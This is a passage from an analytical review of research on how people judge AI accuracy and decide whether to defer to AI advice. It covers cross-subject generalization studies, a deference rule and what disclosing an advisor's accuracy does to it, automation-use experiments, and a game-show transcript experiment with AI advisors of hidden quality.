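In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggested that developers might train AI to avoid the mistakes that most damage trust, rather than simply to give as many good answers as possible. This could stop people from abandoning a good system after one strange reply. But it could also leave users with errors that are harder to catch, because a parent can see at once that advice on baby food doesn't answer the question, while a reasonable-looking misunderstanding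 is easier to miss.

### Generalising from one subject to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, examined how far people carry their conclusions about an AI across subjects, not only within mathematics. They use the term "human generalization function" for how an AI's answer to one question shapes what people expect of it on another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

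For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those in later rounds of the survey. The best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they trained on the earlier examples. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the first answer was right had an accuracy of 60%. GPT-4's accuracy was 64%, though it was given only ten examples to learn from.

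BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). They also suggest that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would often lower people's confidence in the AI on a complex chemistry question, while a right answer would have little effect. This is what the ability model implies. Dreyfuss and Raux think their model can also explain why most pairs had no effect. In their account, people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics, but not to ability in literature.

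Generalising in this way can make a more capable AI less accurate on the questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. They see the limits of the arithmetic model, give it only arithmetic, and get 100 right answers out of 100. They see the other model solve multivariable problems, assume it can do all mathematics, give it all 300 questions, and get 200 right answers. The more capable model answers only two-thirds of its questions correctly, although it does at least as well as the arithmetic model on every question. Whether the user is worse off depends on the stakes, because the more capable model gives them 100 extra right answers but also 100 wrong ones.

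The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker than the example. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models, including GPT-4, on how well their actual answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 had the best score when right and wrong answers counted equally. It had the worst when the weights represented a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer, but the scores were close. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best score was 0.392, for a much weaker model called Alpaca.

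With those weights, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly, and the difference between the two is small enough that it may be due to chance. In addition, BERT supplied the expectations, and nobody decided whether to use a model. The calculus example proves that a more capable model can do worse where people choose to use it, but these scores don't establish that GPT-4 did.

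### Whether projection is a mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. Most users don't know what an AI was trained on, and knowing how people would do gives them a starting point. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid false assumptions but might take much longer to discover what the AI was good for.

Suppose a person is right about an AI's average accuracy but expects it to fall by *b* points for each point of human difficulty, when it really falls by *s*. Their average squared error is then proportional to (*b* − *s*)², compared with *s*² for someone who ignores difficulty. Judging the AI by human difficulty is therefore more accurate than ignoring difficulty whenever *s* is more than half of *b*.

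Participants in the mathematics experiment had a *b* of 0.32, so projecting would have helped them with any AI whose *s* was above 0.16. For ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4, *s* was only about 0.1, so projecting would have hurt. For Google's chatbot Bard, which Dreyfuss and Raux tested on the same problems, *s* was about 0.3, almost exactly what people assumed.

All three are now obsolete, and users have changed too. Only 24% of the people who predicted ChatGPT's answers in 2023 said they had ever interacted with AI. People who use a chatbot every day may be less likely to assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, or may have learned which failures to expect. They would be right to assume this less only if newer models fail on different tasks than people do.

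On long practical tasks, what is hard for people is also hard for AI to some extent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. The best agent completed 20.6% of them, and agents completed almost none of the tasks that took people longest. But tasks that people found easy were often hard for the agents, which would surprise most users.

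*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that completed half of the tasks that took people two and a half hours, but under a quarter of those that took four hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers the rule of thumb that doubling the time a task takes people squares the AI's chance of success. An agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks should then succeed on about 64% of two-hour tasks. Models have improved since these measurements, so the specific times are out of date. The pattern still supports judging AI by what is hard for people, but it concerns only how long tasks take, and a long task may not look hard.

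With shorter questions, the relationship is weaker. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language, and found a rank correlation of 0.47 between people's scores and GPT-5's (1 would mean the same order of difficulty, and 0 no relation). *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools results on AI grading of short school answers, found that questions human graders disagreed on were not reliably harder for AI to grade. But graders can disagree because the marking rules are vague, so their disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

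Strong models can also do many things that people can't. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found that they generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people had failed in all three attempts. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that, on some types of confusing sentence, the strongest models differed from people mainly because they understood more. As a model gets closer to answering everything in a field correctly, human difficulty becomes less useful for predicting its accuracy, and people who judge it by what humans find hard will increasingly underestimate it on hard questions.

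The opposite error can be much larger. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) built 85 visual puzzles that require looking back and forth across an image, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the patches that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6%, Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, and coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs solved between 24.7% and 50.6%. The scores show that a model can be excellent at mathematics and programming and still fail at something most people would consider trivial. They don't show how often an ordinary user would run into this weakness, because Zhang and colleagues designed the puzzles to expose it.

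*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that with such uneven abilities, the type of failure matters as well as the number, because people can't easily plan around failures they don't foresee. Projection works reasonably well for comparing two tasks of the same kind, such as a short programming job and a long one. Concluding that an AI can do an easy task because it has done a hard one of a different kind is much riskier. Someone who has watched a model solve university mathematics would probably trust it to say where a rope ends and have little reason to check.

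## From expected accuracy to deference

Suppose a person earns *x* dollars for a right answer and *y* for a wrong one, whether the answer is their own or the advisor's. They expect to earn p_i·*x* + (1 − p_i)·*y* if they keep their own answer and p_e·*x* + (1 − p_e)·*y* if they defer. The difference is (p_e − p_i)(*x* − *y*). Because a right answer pays more than a wrong one, deferring looks better whenever p_e is higher than p_i, whatever the size of the prize. This is the rule in the model by Bhattacharya and colleagues. The advisor's actual accuracy, p_a, doesn't affect the choice because the person doesn't know it. It only affects how often deferring turns out well.

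A disagreement is itself evidence, so we need to check that the rule holds when the person sees the advisor's answer before deciding whether to defer. Someone who is 70% sure of "yes" and hears "no" from an advisor they expect to be right 80% of the time can't keep both beliefs, since the two probabilities add up to 150%. If the two opinions are independent, the chance that the advisor is right and the person wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. When they disagree, the advisor therefore has a 24/38, or 63%, chance of being right. In general, the advisor's answer is more likely to be right when p_e(1 − p_i) > p_i(1 − p_e), which simplifies to p_e > p_i. The rule still holds, but the person should be less sure of the advisor's answer than they were before the disagreement.

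The rule also assumes equal stakes, but in practice people may care how they got an answer. If working out their own answer takes effort worth *c* dollars, they should defer whenever p_e is above p_i − *c*/(*x* − *y*). With a three-dollar prize and 30 cents' worth of effort, they should use an advisor they expect to be up to ten percentage points less accurate than themselves. Pride in getting the answer themselves raises the accuracy they should require of an advisor.

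When people can say "I don't know" without gain or loss, and a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. Anyone who expects an advisor to be right most of the time then has no reason to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. When the experimenters rewarded accuracy, participants sought advice less and answered more accurately, but still rarely abstained. They may have expected the AI to be more accurate than it was. The paper suggests another possibility, that having a fluent answer available makes people decide too readily that they know enough to respond.

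### When disclosure changes the choice

Telling someone the advisor's actual accuracy replaces p_e with p_a in the comparison. Their choice changes only if p_i lies between p_e and p_a. The table shows four examples.

| Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy | Self-confidence | Choice without disclosure | Choice with disclosure | Change in the chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 80% | Keep own answer | Keep own answer | None |
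| 70% | 40% | 50% | Defer | Keep own answer | +10 points |
| 70% | 40% | 35% | Defer | Defer | None |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | Keep own answer | Defer | +20 points |

In the first three rows, the person overestimates the advisor by 30 points, but the mistake matters only in the second. Disclosure can't improve accuracy on a single question by more than the gap between p_e and p_a, because it helps only when p_i falls inside that gap. Someone who is wrong about an AI by three points can therefore lose at most three points of accuracy from that mistake.

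Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that people know their own chance of being right, and under that assumption disclosing the AI's accuracy never makes anyone worse off. If people misjudge their own chance, disclosure can do harm. Suppose someone is 70% sure of an answer but is right on only half of such answers, and they expect 80% accuracy from an AI that is right 60% of the time. Without disclosure, they defer to the AI and are right 60% of the time. If they learn the AI's true accuracy, they keep their own answer and are right 50% of the time. Disclosure hurts them because it corrects their overestimate of the AI, which had offset their overestimate of themselves.

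### One question at a time

People are surer of some answers than others, so whether they should defer to an advisor depends on the question. Someone who expects an advisor to be right 75% of the time should defer on a question where they are 55% sure and keep their own answer where they are 90% sure. Their deference rate is the share of questions on which they are less than 75% sure, so it depends on how their confidence is distributed as well as on its average.

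Imagine two people who expect an AI to be right 75% of the time. Each answers ten questions and is 70% sure on average. One is 70% sure of every answer and defers on all ten. The other is 50% sure of five answers and 90% sure of the rest, so they defer on five. If both lower their expectation of the AI to 65%, the first stops deferring, while the second still defers on the same five questions. An experimenter who saw only the second person might conclude that expected accuracy has no effect on deference.

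Expected accuracy also varies between questions. In the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, as problems got harder, predictions of ChatGPT's accuracy fell about half as fast as predictions of a person's. If people judge their own chances as they judge other people's, the gap between p_e and p_i widens as questions get harder. They should then defer most on hard questions, even though they expect the AI to be least accurate on them.

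There is some evidence that people are less likely to adopt an AI's answer on questions where they are more confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, equivalent to a drop from 50% of the time to about 37%. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people. Biswas and colleagues found that self-confidence and belief in the AI's accuracy each predicted delegation, with belief in the AI's accuracy having the larger effect.

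The same two beliefs matter when the advice is a piece of writing. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured how closely people's final answers resembled the text that an AI had suggested. People who were more confident in their own planning ability gave answers that were less similar to the suggestion, and those who were more confident in the AI gave answers that were more similar. The study found no sign that either kind of confidence changed the effect of the other.

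### Combining two opinions

Choosing between two answers wastes information if a person can report a probability or move part of the way toward the advice. If the person and the AI have independent evidence on a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the person should multiply their own odds by the AI's. If the person is 70% confident that a statement is true, their odds are 7 to 3. If the AI is 80% confident, its odds are 4 to 1. The product is 28 to 3, or about 90%.

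| Person's probability that the statement is true | AI's probability | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 70% | 20% | 37% |
| 90% | 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |

In the third row, the person should keep their answer but become much less sure of it. A measure that counts only switches would record no influence from the AI.

The calculation goes wrong if the two opinions share information. Suppose 65% of all statements in a set are true. A person and an AI that know only this will both say 65%. Multiplying their odds gives 78%, although neither has any evidence about the particular statement. The shared starting odds should count only once. Opinions also overlap when the person and the AI have learned from the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

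People tend to move too little toward an advisor's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* cites earlier research in which people typically moved about a third of the way, when averaging their own answer with the advisor's would have been more accurate. People who use automated aids also often do worse than they would by ideally combining their own judgment with the aid's. Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* compared people who had a 93% reliable aid with seven statistical models of how the two judgments might be combined.

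### The soldier-detection studies

Engineering psychologists had proposed a similar rule long before chatbots. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, argued that making an aid more reliable won't increase its use until people believe it is more reliable than they are. They drew on experiments by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant by hand or automatically. How much people used the automation depended on how good they thought it was compared with themselves. But habit mattered too, since people seldom changed how much they used it within a session, even after a failure.

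Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to overrate both their own ability and that of unfamiliar machines. They tested students on about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. Each slide appeared for three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a camouflaged soldier. A program called a contrast detector also classified each slide as containing a soldier or not.

Before starting, students expected the detector to make about 14 errors on 200 slides, which is 93% accuracy. Other students, who would get a previous participant's answers instead, expected about 46 errors, or 77% accuracy. The instructions had said that neither aid was perfect. These figures are direct evidence of the high expectations that Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues inferred when they proposed the perfect automation schema. They don't show that students with the highest expectations reacted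 worst to errors.

In one set of studies, students judged each slide before seeing the detector's verdict. After the last slide, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, 67% ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

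In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish three ways to make such a mistake. People may not realise they have a choice, may misjudge how good the options are, or may knowingly pick the worse one. The students clearly knew they had a choice, and the feedback should have corrected any misjudgment, unless they doubted it or thought their luck would change. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants said they kept their own decisions because they trusted the detector less than themselves.

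Others gave reasons unrelated to accuracy. Some felt obliged to rely on themselves, and one student explained that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". This kind of reason was more common when the aid was another person (44%) than when it was a machine (17%). Dzindolet and colleagues also suspected that students liked to feel in control. When students learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71% said that relying on the aid would not earn them more, as the rule implies.

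Because the sums were small, a weak preference of this sort could explain much of the result. Suppose a student is right on 80% of slides and the detector on 90%. Choosing the detector raises the expected reward for ten trials from $4.00 to $4.50. A student who values making a correct decision themselves at 6.25 cents more than having the detector make it would be indifferent between the two. The 81% figure therefore shows that p_e > p_i isn't enough to make people defer when little is at stake, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do with a medical diagnosis.

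The pattern seemed to reverse when students saw the detector's verdict before giving their own. In this experiment, the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and students knew the figure. They erred on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that students over-relied on the detector more often than they under-relied on it. The researchers attributed this to automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's answer as a shortcut instead of looking carefully.

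Those two error rates show that the detector influenced the students, but not that it influenced them too much. If we treat them as ordinary error rates that held for all three detectors, a student with the 90% detector would err on 14.4% of slides, compared with 10% for always following it, and so relied on it too little. A student with the 60% detector would err on 18.6% of slides, far fewer than the detector's 40%. The two sets of studies also differ in more than timing, since one asked for a single choice about payment at the end and the other measured answers to individual slides. The results suggest that people find it easier to go along with an answer they have already seen than to give up their own earlier answers, but the studies don't isolate that effect.

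Students did not rely more on the 90% detector than on the 60% one. This is harder to reconcile with the rule than the 81% figure is, because students' confidence must have varied from slide to slide, and the more accurate detector's accuracy should have exceeded it on more slides. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that students might have relied more on the 90% detector if they had been reminded of its accuracy throughout the task.

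### Whether to use advice, and how much

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, divide the response to advice into two stages. A person first decides whether to use the advice at all (activation), then how much to change their judgment (integration). This activation-integration model differs from multiplying odds, which would have people change their judgment at least slightly whenever advice contains any information.

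In the experiments behind the model, American participants answered 32 two-choice questions on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. They then saw advice and could move the slider. Some participants thought the advice came from an AI and others thought it came from people. Both groups saw the same advice, based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, and read that it was 80% accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues counted a participant as activated if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width.

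| Task | Who participants thought would do better | Activation with "human" advice | Activation with "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting to an art period | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Recognising a city from a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Detecting sarcasm | Humans | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Guessing a person's income level | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |

In each task, participants used advice more often when it came from the source they thought was better. In a regression covering all four tasks, a participant whose belief in their advisor was one standard deviation higher had about 28% higher odds of using the advice. Once the regression included this belief, the label "AI" had no clear effect of its own. Prior beliefs therefore seem to explain most of the difference in how people treated AI and human advice, though they did not predict how far people moved their answers.

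Self-confidence mattered more than beliefs about the source. Each additional standard deviation of confidence in the first answer was associated with about 44% lower odds of activation, and confident people also moved their answers less. Part of this is an artefact of the slider, because someone at the end of the scale can't move further when the advice agrees with them.

Vodrahalli and colleagues measured a belief slightly different from p_e. They asked whether an AI or the average person would do better, so a participant could favour the AI on that question yet think themselves better than both. They also asked the question after the task, though a small group who answered it both before and after showed no systematic change. The stages may also be less separate than they look. Someone who thinks little of an advisor may use its advice only when they are almost guessing, and will then move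 their answer a long way, which would hide any effect of belief on the size of the move.

The effect of prior belief was similar in Britain, and weaker and statistically unclear in Asia. When the art advice was described as 65% or 95% accurate instead of 80%, the effect disappeared or reversed. Among 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy skin lesions, activation was about 30% with either label and prior belief had no detectable effect, though more experienced doctors used advice less. The evidence that beliefs about the source determine whether people use advice is therefore fairly good for ordinary people who are told the advice is 80% accurate, and limited for other groups and accuracy levels.

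### Overruling a system known to be better

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked people for both numbers in the rule. The 160 participants first judged alone whether each of 40 pairs of face photographs showed the same person. They then judged 40 more pairs while seeing the verdicts of a simulated facial recognition system, which the instructions said was 95% accurate. Between the two parts, they estimated the system's accuracy at 88% on average and their own at 64%.

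Given those figures, participants should have accepted every verdict, which would have given them a score of 95%. They scored 91.3%, compared with 82.2% without the system. The published averages imply that each participant overruled the system about 3.7 times in 40 and was right about 1.1 of those times. Overruling improves accuracy only if it is right more often than wrong, and most of these decisions were mistakes.

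Differences between participants fit the rule better. Those who rated the system further above themselves gained more from it, with a correlation of 0.27. The correlation was 0.32 for a similar measure, trust in the system minus self-confidence. The 25 participants who thought they were better than the system achieved a median of 22% of the possible improvement over their unaided score, compared with 60% for the others, although they had not been noticeably better at matching faces without the system. However, participants who said they trusted the system caught fewer of its errors than those who did not.

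Participants underestimated themselves by 18 points and still overruled a system that they rated well above themselves. This can be consistent, because a person can think they are bad at matching faces in general but feel certain that one pair shows two different people. Whether they defer depends on how they compare themselves with the system on that pair, and an overall self-rating is a poor guide to that comparison. Participants may even have expected to overrule the system. Before using it, they predicted that they would score only 81.5% with its help, and 79% of them predicted a score below the 95% they could have achieved by always agreeing with it.

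### Overconfidence or distrust

When people defer too little, either p_e is too low or p_i is too high. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to separate the two. They asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and paid them for accuracy. With each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which Agarwal and colleagues had adjusted so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% were true. Participants could search the web and learned the right answer after each judgment.

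Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it was undecided, judging 62% of statements correctly when the AI alone would have got only half right. But when the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They were also overconfident, since 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true.

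To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues ran a second experiment in which participants judged some statements with the AI's estimates and others without. The judgments made without the AI showed how informative people's own opinions were, which let the researchers work out how people combined those opinions with the AI's estimates. They then calculated that accuracy would have risen by 1.7 percentage points if participants had weighted their own evidence correctly but still treated the AI as they did. Correcting only the weight on the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points, and perfect use of both would have raised it by 2.2.

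The same analysis gives each opinion a weight, which is the power to which the person raises that opinion's odds before multiplying the two together. Both weights should be 1, but participants gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. On a question where both answers start out equally likely, they would treat their own evidence as justifying 80% confidence when it justified only 70%, and would treat an AI estimate of 80% as if it were 75%. If the two disagreed, they would overrule the AI when they should defer. In an earlier study of radiologists, Agarwal and other colleagues had found weights of 0.26 on the AI and 0.87 on the doctors' own judgment. A radiologist with those weights would treat the same AI estimate as about 59% and their own evidence as justifying about 68%. They would also overrule the AI, but because they distrusted it rather than because they overrated their own evidence.

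Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. The fact-checking experiment gave participants unusually good reasons to trust the AI. The instructions explained that its probabilities were accurate, participants answered questions to check that they understood, and they saw the correct answer each time. People who know nothing about an AI's accuracy could misjudge it far more. Separating the two causes also depends on assumptions, such as that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and Agarwal and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

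The better the AI, the more overconfidence reduces accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people shown the probabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol with web access would be right on 83.0% of the statements if they responded as they had to GPT-4o's in 2024. The model itself is right on 86.4%.

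## An experiment with hidden advisor quality

If people don't know how accurate an advisor is, the deference rule implies that they will follow a good one and a bad one equally often, because they expect the same of both. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this with their game-show transcripts. They gave 545 Americans an AI that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and told only half of them its accuracy. In a working paper revised in February 2025, they conclude that people who don't know an AI performs poorly follow it and miss lies they would have caught alone, and that disclosing its accuracy prevents this. There is good evidence that disclosure changed how often people followed the AI, but much weaker evidence that it made them more accurate.

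### Three advisors from one AI

Each episode of *To Tell the Truth* began with a sworn statement by the real person. In one transcript, that person was William Hackett, an army captain who had climbed the highest mountains on five continents. When a judge asked how high Mount Whitney was, Number One said 14,496 feet, Number Two said 14,400 and Number Three said 20,000. The real Hackett had to answer truthfully, but the impostors could lie. The three contestants shared $250 for every judge who guessed wrong.

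Bhattacharya and colleagues transcribed 195 episodes and kept the 132 in which most judges explained their guesses by what the contestants said rather than how they looked or sounded. They shuffled the contestants' numbers so that participants couldn't look up the answers. Given instructions written for the task, GPT-4 picked the real person in 74 of the 132 transcripts, or 56%.

All three advisors were this system. To make the 20% advisor, Bhattacharya and colleagues randomly drew one transcript from the 74 in which the AI was right and four from the 58 in which it was wrong. The 40% advisor had two right and three wrong, and the 60% advisor three right and two wrong. Everyone with the same advisor read the same five transcripts.

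Participants rated their confidence in their own five guesses before they saw the AI's. In the hidden condition, they learned only that an AI had read the same five transcripts. In the disclosed condition, they also learned how many of its guesses were right.

| AI's accuracy | Condition | Participants' accuracy before advice | Switched to the AI's guess | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
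| 20% | Hidden | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Disclosed | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | Hidden | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Disclosed | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | Hidden | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Disclosed | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

In the hidden condition, participants switched about equally often whichever advisor they had (22%, 24% and 25%). At the end, they estimated how many of the AI's five guesses were right. The median answer was three for every advisor, and the averages were equivalent to 54%, 56% and 58%. Participants evidently couldn't tell a bad advisor from a good one from its guesses alone.

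With disclosure, participants switched 14%, 17% and 23% of the time. The drop was statistically clear for the two weaker advisors but could easily be chance for the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this difference to participants' expectations. Someone who assumes an advisor is 60% accurate will think less of it on learning that its accuracy is 20% or 40%, but has no reason to change their view if it is 60%.

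These switch rates cover all transcripts, including those where the participant and the AI had already made the same guess. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about two-thirds of transcripts. Participants in the hidden condition would then have switched in roughly 33% to 38% of disagreements.

### Whether disclosure improved accuracy

Participants with the worst advisor fell from 30.1% right to 25.5% when they didn't know its accuracy, and from 25.5% to 25.1% when they did. (Bhattacharya and colleagues call the second change a gain of 0.4 points, though the rates they report show a fall.) They conclude that disclosure prevented a loss, but the two groups ended up almost level, with 116 right answers out of 455 in the hidden condition and 114 in the disclosed one. The disclosed group lost less because it started lower, and that initial gap was due to chance, since neither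 group had heard of the AI when it made its first guesses.

Comparing the changes is still a legitimate method, and in a randomised experiment it can be more precise than comparing the final scores. Here the changes differ by 4.2 points (p = 0.028). But a group's starting point also affects how far its score can fall, because giving up a wrong guess doesn't lower the score.

Relying less on the AI could explain only part of the difference. The hidden group switched 98 times and ended up with 21 fewer right answers, while the disclosed group switched 62 times and ended up with two fewer. At the hidden group's rate of loss per switch, the disclosed group would have lost 13. Switching less therefore accounts for about 8 of the 19 answers saved, or 1.7 of the 4.2 points. The rest is because the disclosed group's switches did less harm on average, perhaps because it had fewer right answers to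 give up.

The p-value also treats a participant's five answers as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests.

The extra groups in which participants estimated the AI's accuracy before seeing its guesses are a small repeat of the experiment, with about 30 people for each advisor in each condition. With the worst advisor, accuracy fell by 4.7 points when its quality was hidden and by 6.7 points when participants knew it. These are net losses of seven and ten right answers out of 150, so the difference between the conditions means little, but there is no sign that disclosure helped.

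Final accuracy differed detectably between the conditions only for the 40% advisor, at 44.0% with disclosure and 37.5% without (p = 0.049). Lower reliance probably doesn't explain this difference, because participants were right on about 41% of these transcripts on their own, so switching less often to an AI that was right on 40% should have made almost no difference to their accuracy. Participants in the disclosure condition may have been better at choosing when to switch, or the result may be luck. Across all three advisors, final accuracy was 38.4% with disclosure and 37.1% without, which is not a statistically detectable difference.

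Disclosure couldn't have helped much with the worst advisor. On its transcripts, participants were right 28% of the time on their own, so always following the AI would have lowered their accuracy by only eight percentage points.

Participants could have gained more by avoiding the contestant the AI picked. An AI that picks the right contestant only once in five tries does worse than chance. The real person is one of the other two contestants 80% of the time, so choosing between those two at random would have been right 40% of the time. The experiment didn't allow this, because participants could submit only their own first guess or the AI's.

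### Too little reliance on the best advisor

Participants estimated, on average, that their own guesses had about a 62% chance of being right, but they were right 35% of the time. The confidence slider started at 50, which may have pulled some answers up from 33%, the chance that a blind guess is right, though people who left it at 50 were still overconfident.

This overconfidence reduced participants' accuracy most when the AI was good. With the 60% advisor, participants were right on 37% of transcripts alone, so they should have followed the AI every time. They reached 48% without disclosure and 46% with it, 12 to 14 points below what always following the AI would have given them. Relying on the worst advisor lowered their accuracy by about five points.

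Bhattacharya and colleagues call the best advisor the "good" case because it raised accuracy by ten points whether or not participants knew how accurate it was. They infer that disclosure matters less when an AI is as good as people expect. But disclosure made no difference here partly because participants thought they were also right about 60% of the time. If they had known their own accuracy, the AI's 60% would have been a strong reason to follow it.

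Someone who knew nothing about the AI and always submitted its guess would have been right on 40% of transcripts across the three advisors, slightly more than the 38% for participants who knew how many of the AI's guesses were right.

Participants also responded less to the disclosed figure than their own stated confidence implied, so overconfidence is only part of the explanation. The next table compares how often they switched with how often they should have under the rule, given their confidence. The predictions assume that confidence followed a bell curve and that participants disagreed with the AI on two-thirds of transcripts.

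| Disclosed accuracy | Switching predicted by the rule | Actual switching |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 3% | 14% |
| 40% | about 13% | 17% |
| 60% | about 33% | 23% |

Participants who knew the AI's accuracy switched to its answer too often when it was bad and too rarely when it was fairly good. Switching to the 20% advisor is especially hard to defend, because anyone who picks the most likely of three contestants should be at least 33% sure. Some participants may have overlooked or doubted the stated accuracy. Others may have moved the confidence slider without much thought, which would make the predictions too extreme.

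### Whether expectations caused the switching

In the hidden condition, participants who expected the AI to be more accurate switched more often. After adjusting for confidence and perceived difficulty, each additional answer out of five that they expected the AI to get right (20 points of expected accuracy) was associated with a switch rate 4.4 percentage points higher. Twenty more points of self-confidence were associated with a switch rate about 5.5 points lower. The rule implies that the two effects should be equal and opposite, and their sizes are fairly close.

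Bhattacharya and colleagues go further and say that undue reliance on the weaker advisors was "entirely driven" by the gap between expected and actual accuracy. Their regression allows a rough check of this claim. Participants with the worst advisor thought it had got 2.7 transcripts right, when it had got one. The regression estimates 4.4 points of switching per expected correct answer, so correcting that belief should reduce switching by 7.4 points, and disclosure reduced it by 7.9. For the 40% advisor, the same calculation predicts a reduction of 3.6 points, but the actual one was 7.2. Expectations could therefore account for nearly all of the drop for the worst advisor and about half of the drop for the 40% advisor.

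The calculation assumes that participants' beliefs caused them to switch. The experimenters randomly assigned disclosure but not beliefs, and in the main groups they asked about beliefs last. Someone who had just submitted four of the AI's guesses had a motive to say that the AI was usually right.

Participants also ranked themselves against others on a scale where, according to the paper, 1 was the top quarter and 4 the bottom. Those who gave higher numbers switched less, so people who thought they were worse than others relied less on the AI. This contradicts both the rule and the finding on confidence, unless the scale's labels are reversed.

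Asking for beliefs first changed how often people switched, so it doesn't settle the question. With the worst advisor, it raised switching from 22% to 31% in the hidden condition and from 14% to 23% in the disclosed one. With the best advisor, it made almost no difference. People in the hidden condition couldn't know which advisor they had, so a wish to act consistently with the number they had just given would not explain why switching rose so much only with the worst advisor. The cause may be the small groups or something about those five transcripts.

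Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant difference between beliefs stated before and after seeing the AI's guesses, and they treat the two as interchangeable. But they compared only a few groups at a time. Taken together, the 181 people who answered first expected an average of 3.2 right answers out of five, compared with 2.8 for the 274 who answered last in the hidden condition. The difference is more than three standard errors.

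The 64% is closer to a true prior, because those participants hadn't yet seen any of the AI's guesses. The others may have lowered their estimates when the AI disagreed with them. Payment may also have contributed to the difference, since only the people who answered first could earn money for a correct estimate.

### A reasonable estimate of an unusual sample

Over all 132 transcripts, the AI was right 56% of the time, exactly the average estimate that participants in the hidden condition gave at the end. The match is partly luck, because participants tend to choose the middle options. Still, neither 56% nor 64% greatly overestimates this system's accuracy. Participants with the worst advisor were wrong because the experimenters had picked mostly transcripts on which the AI failed, without telling them.

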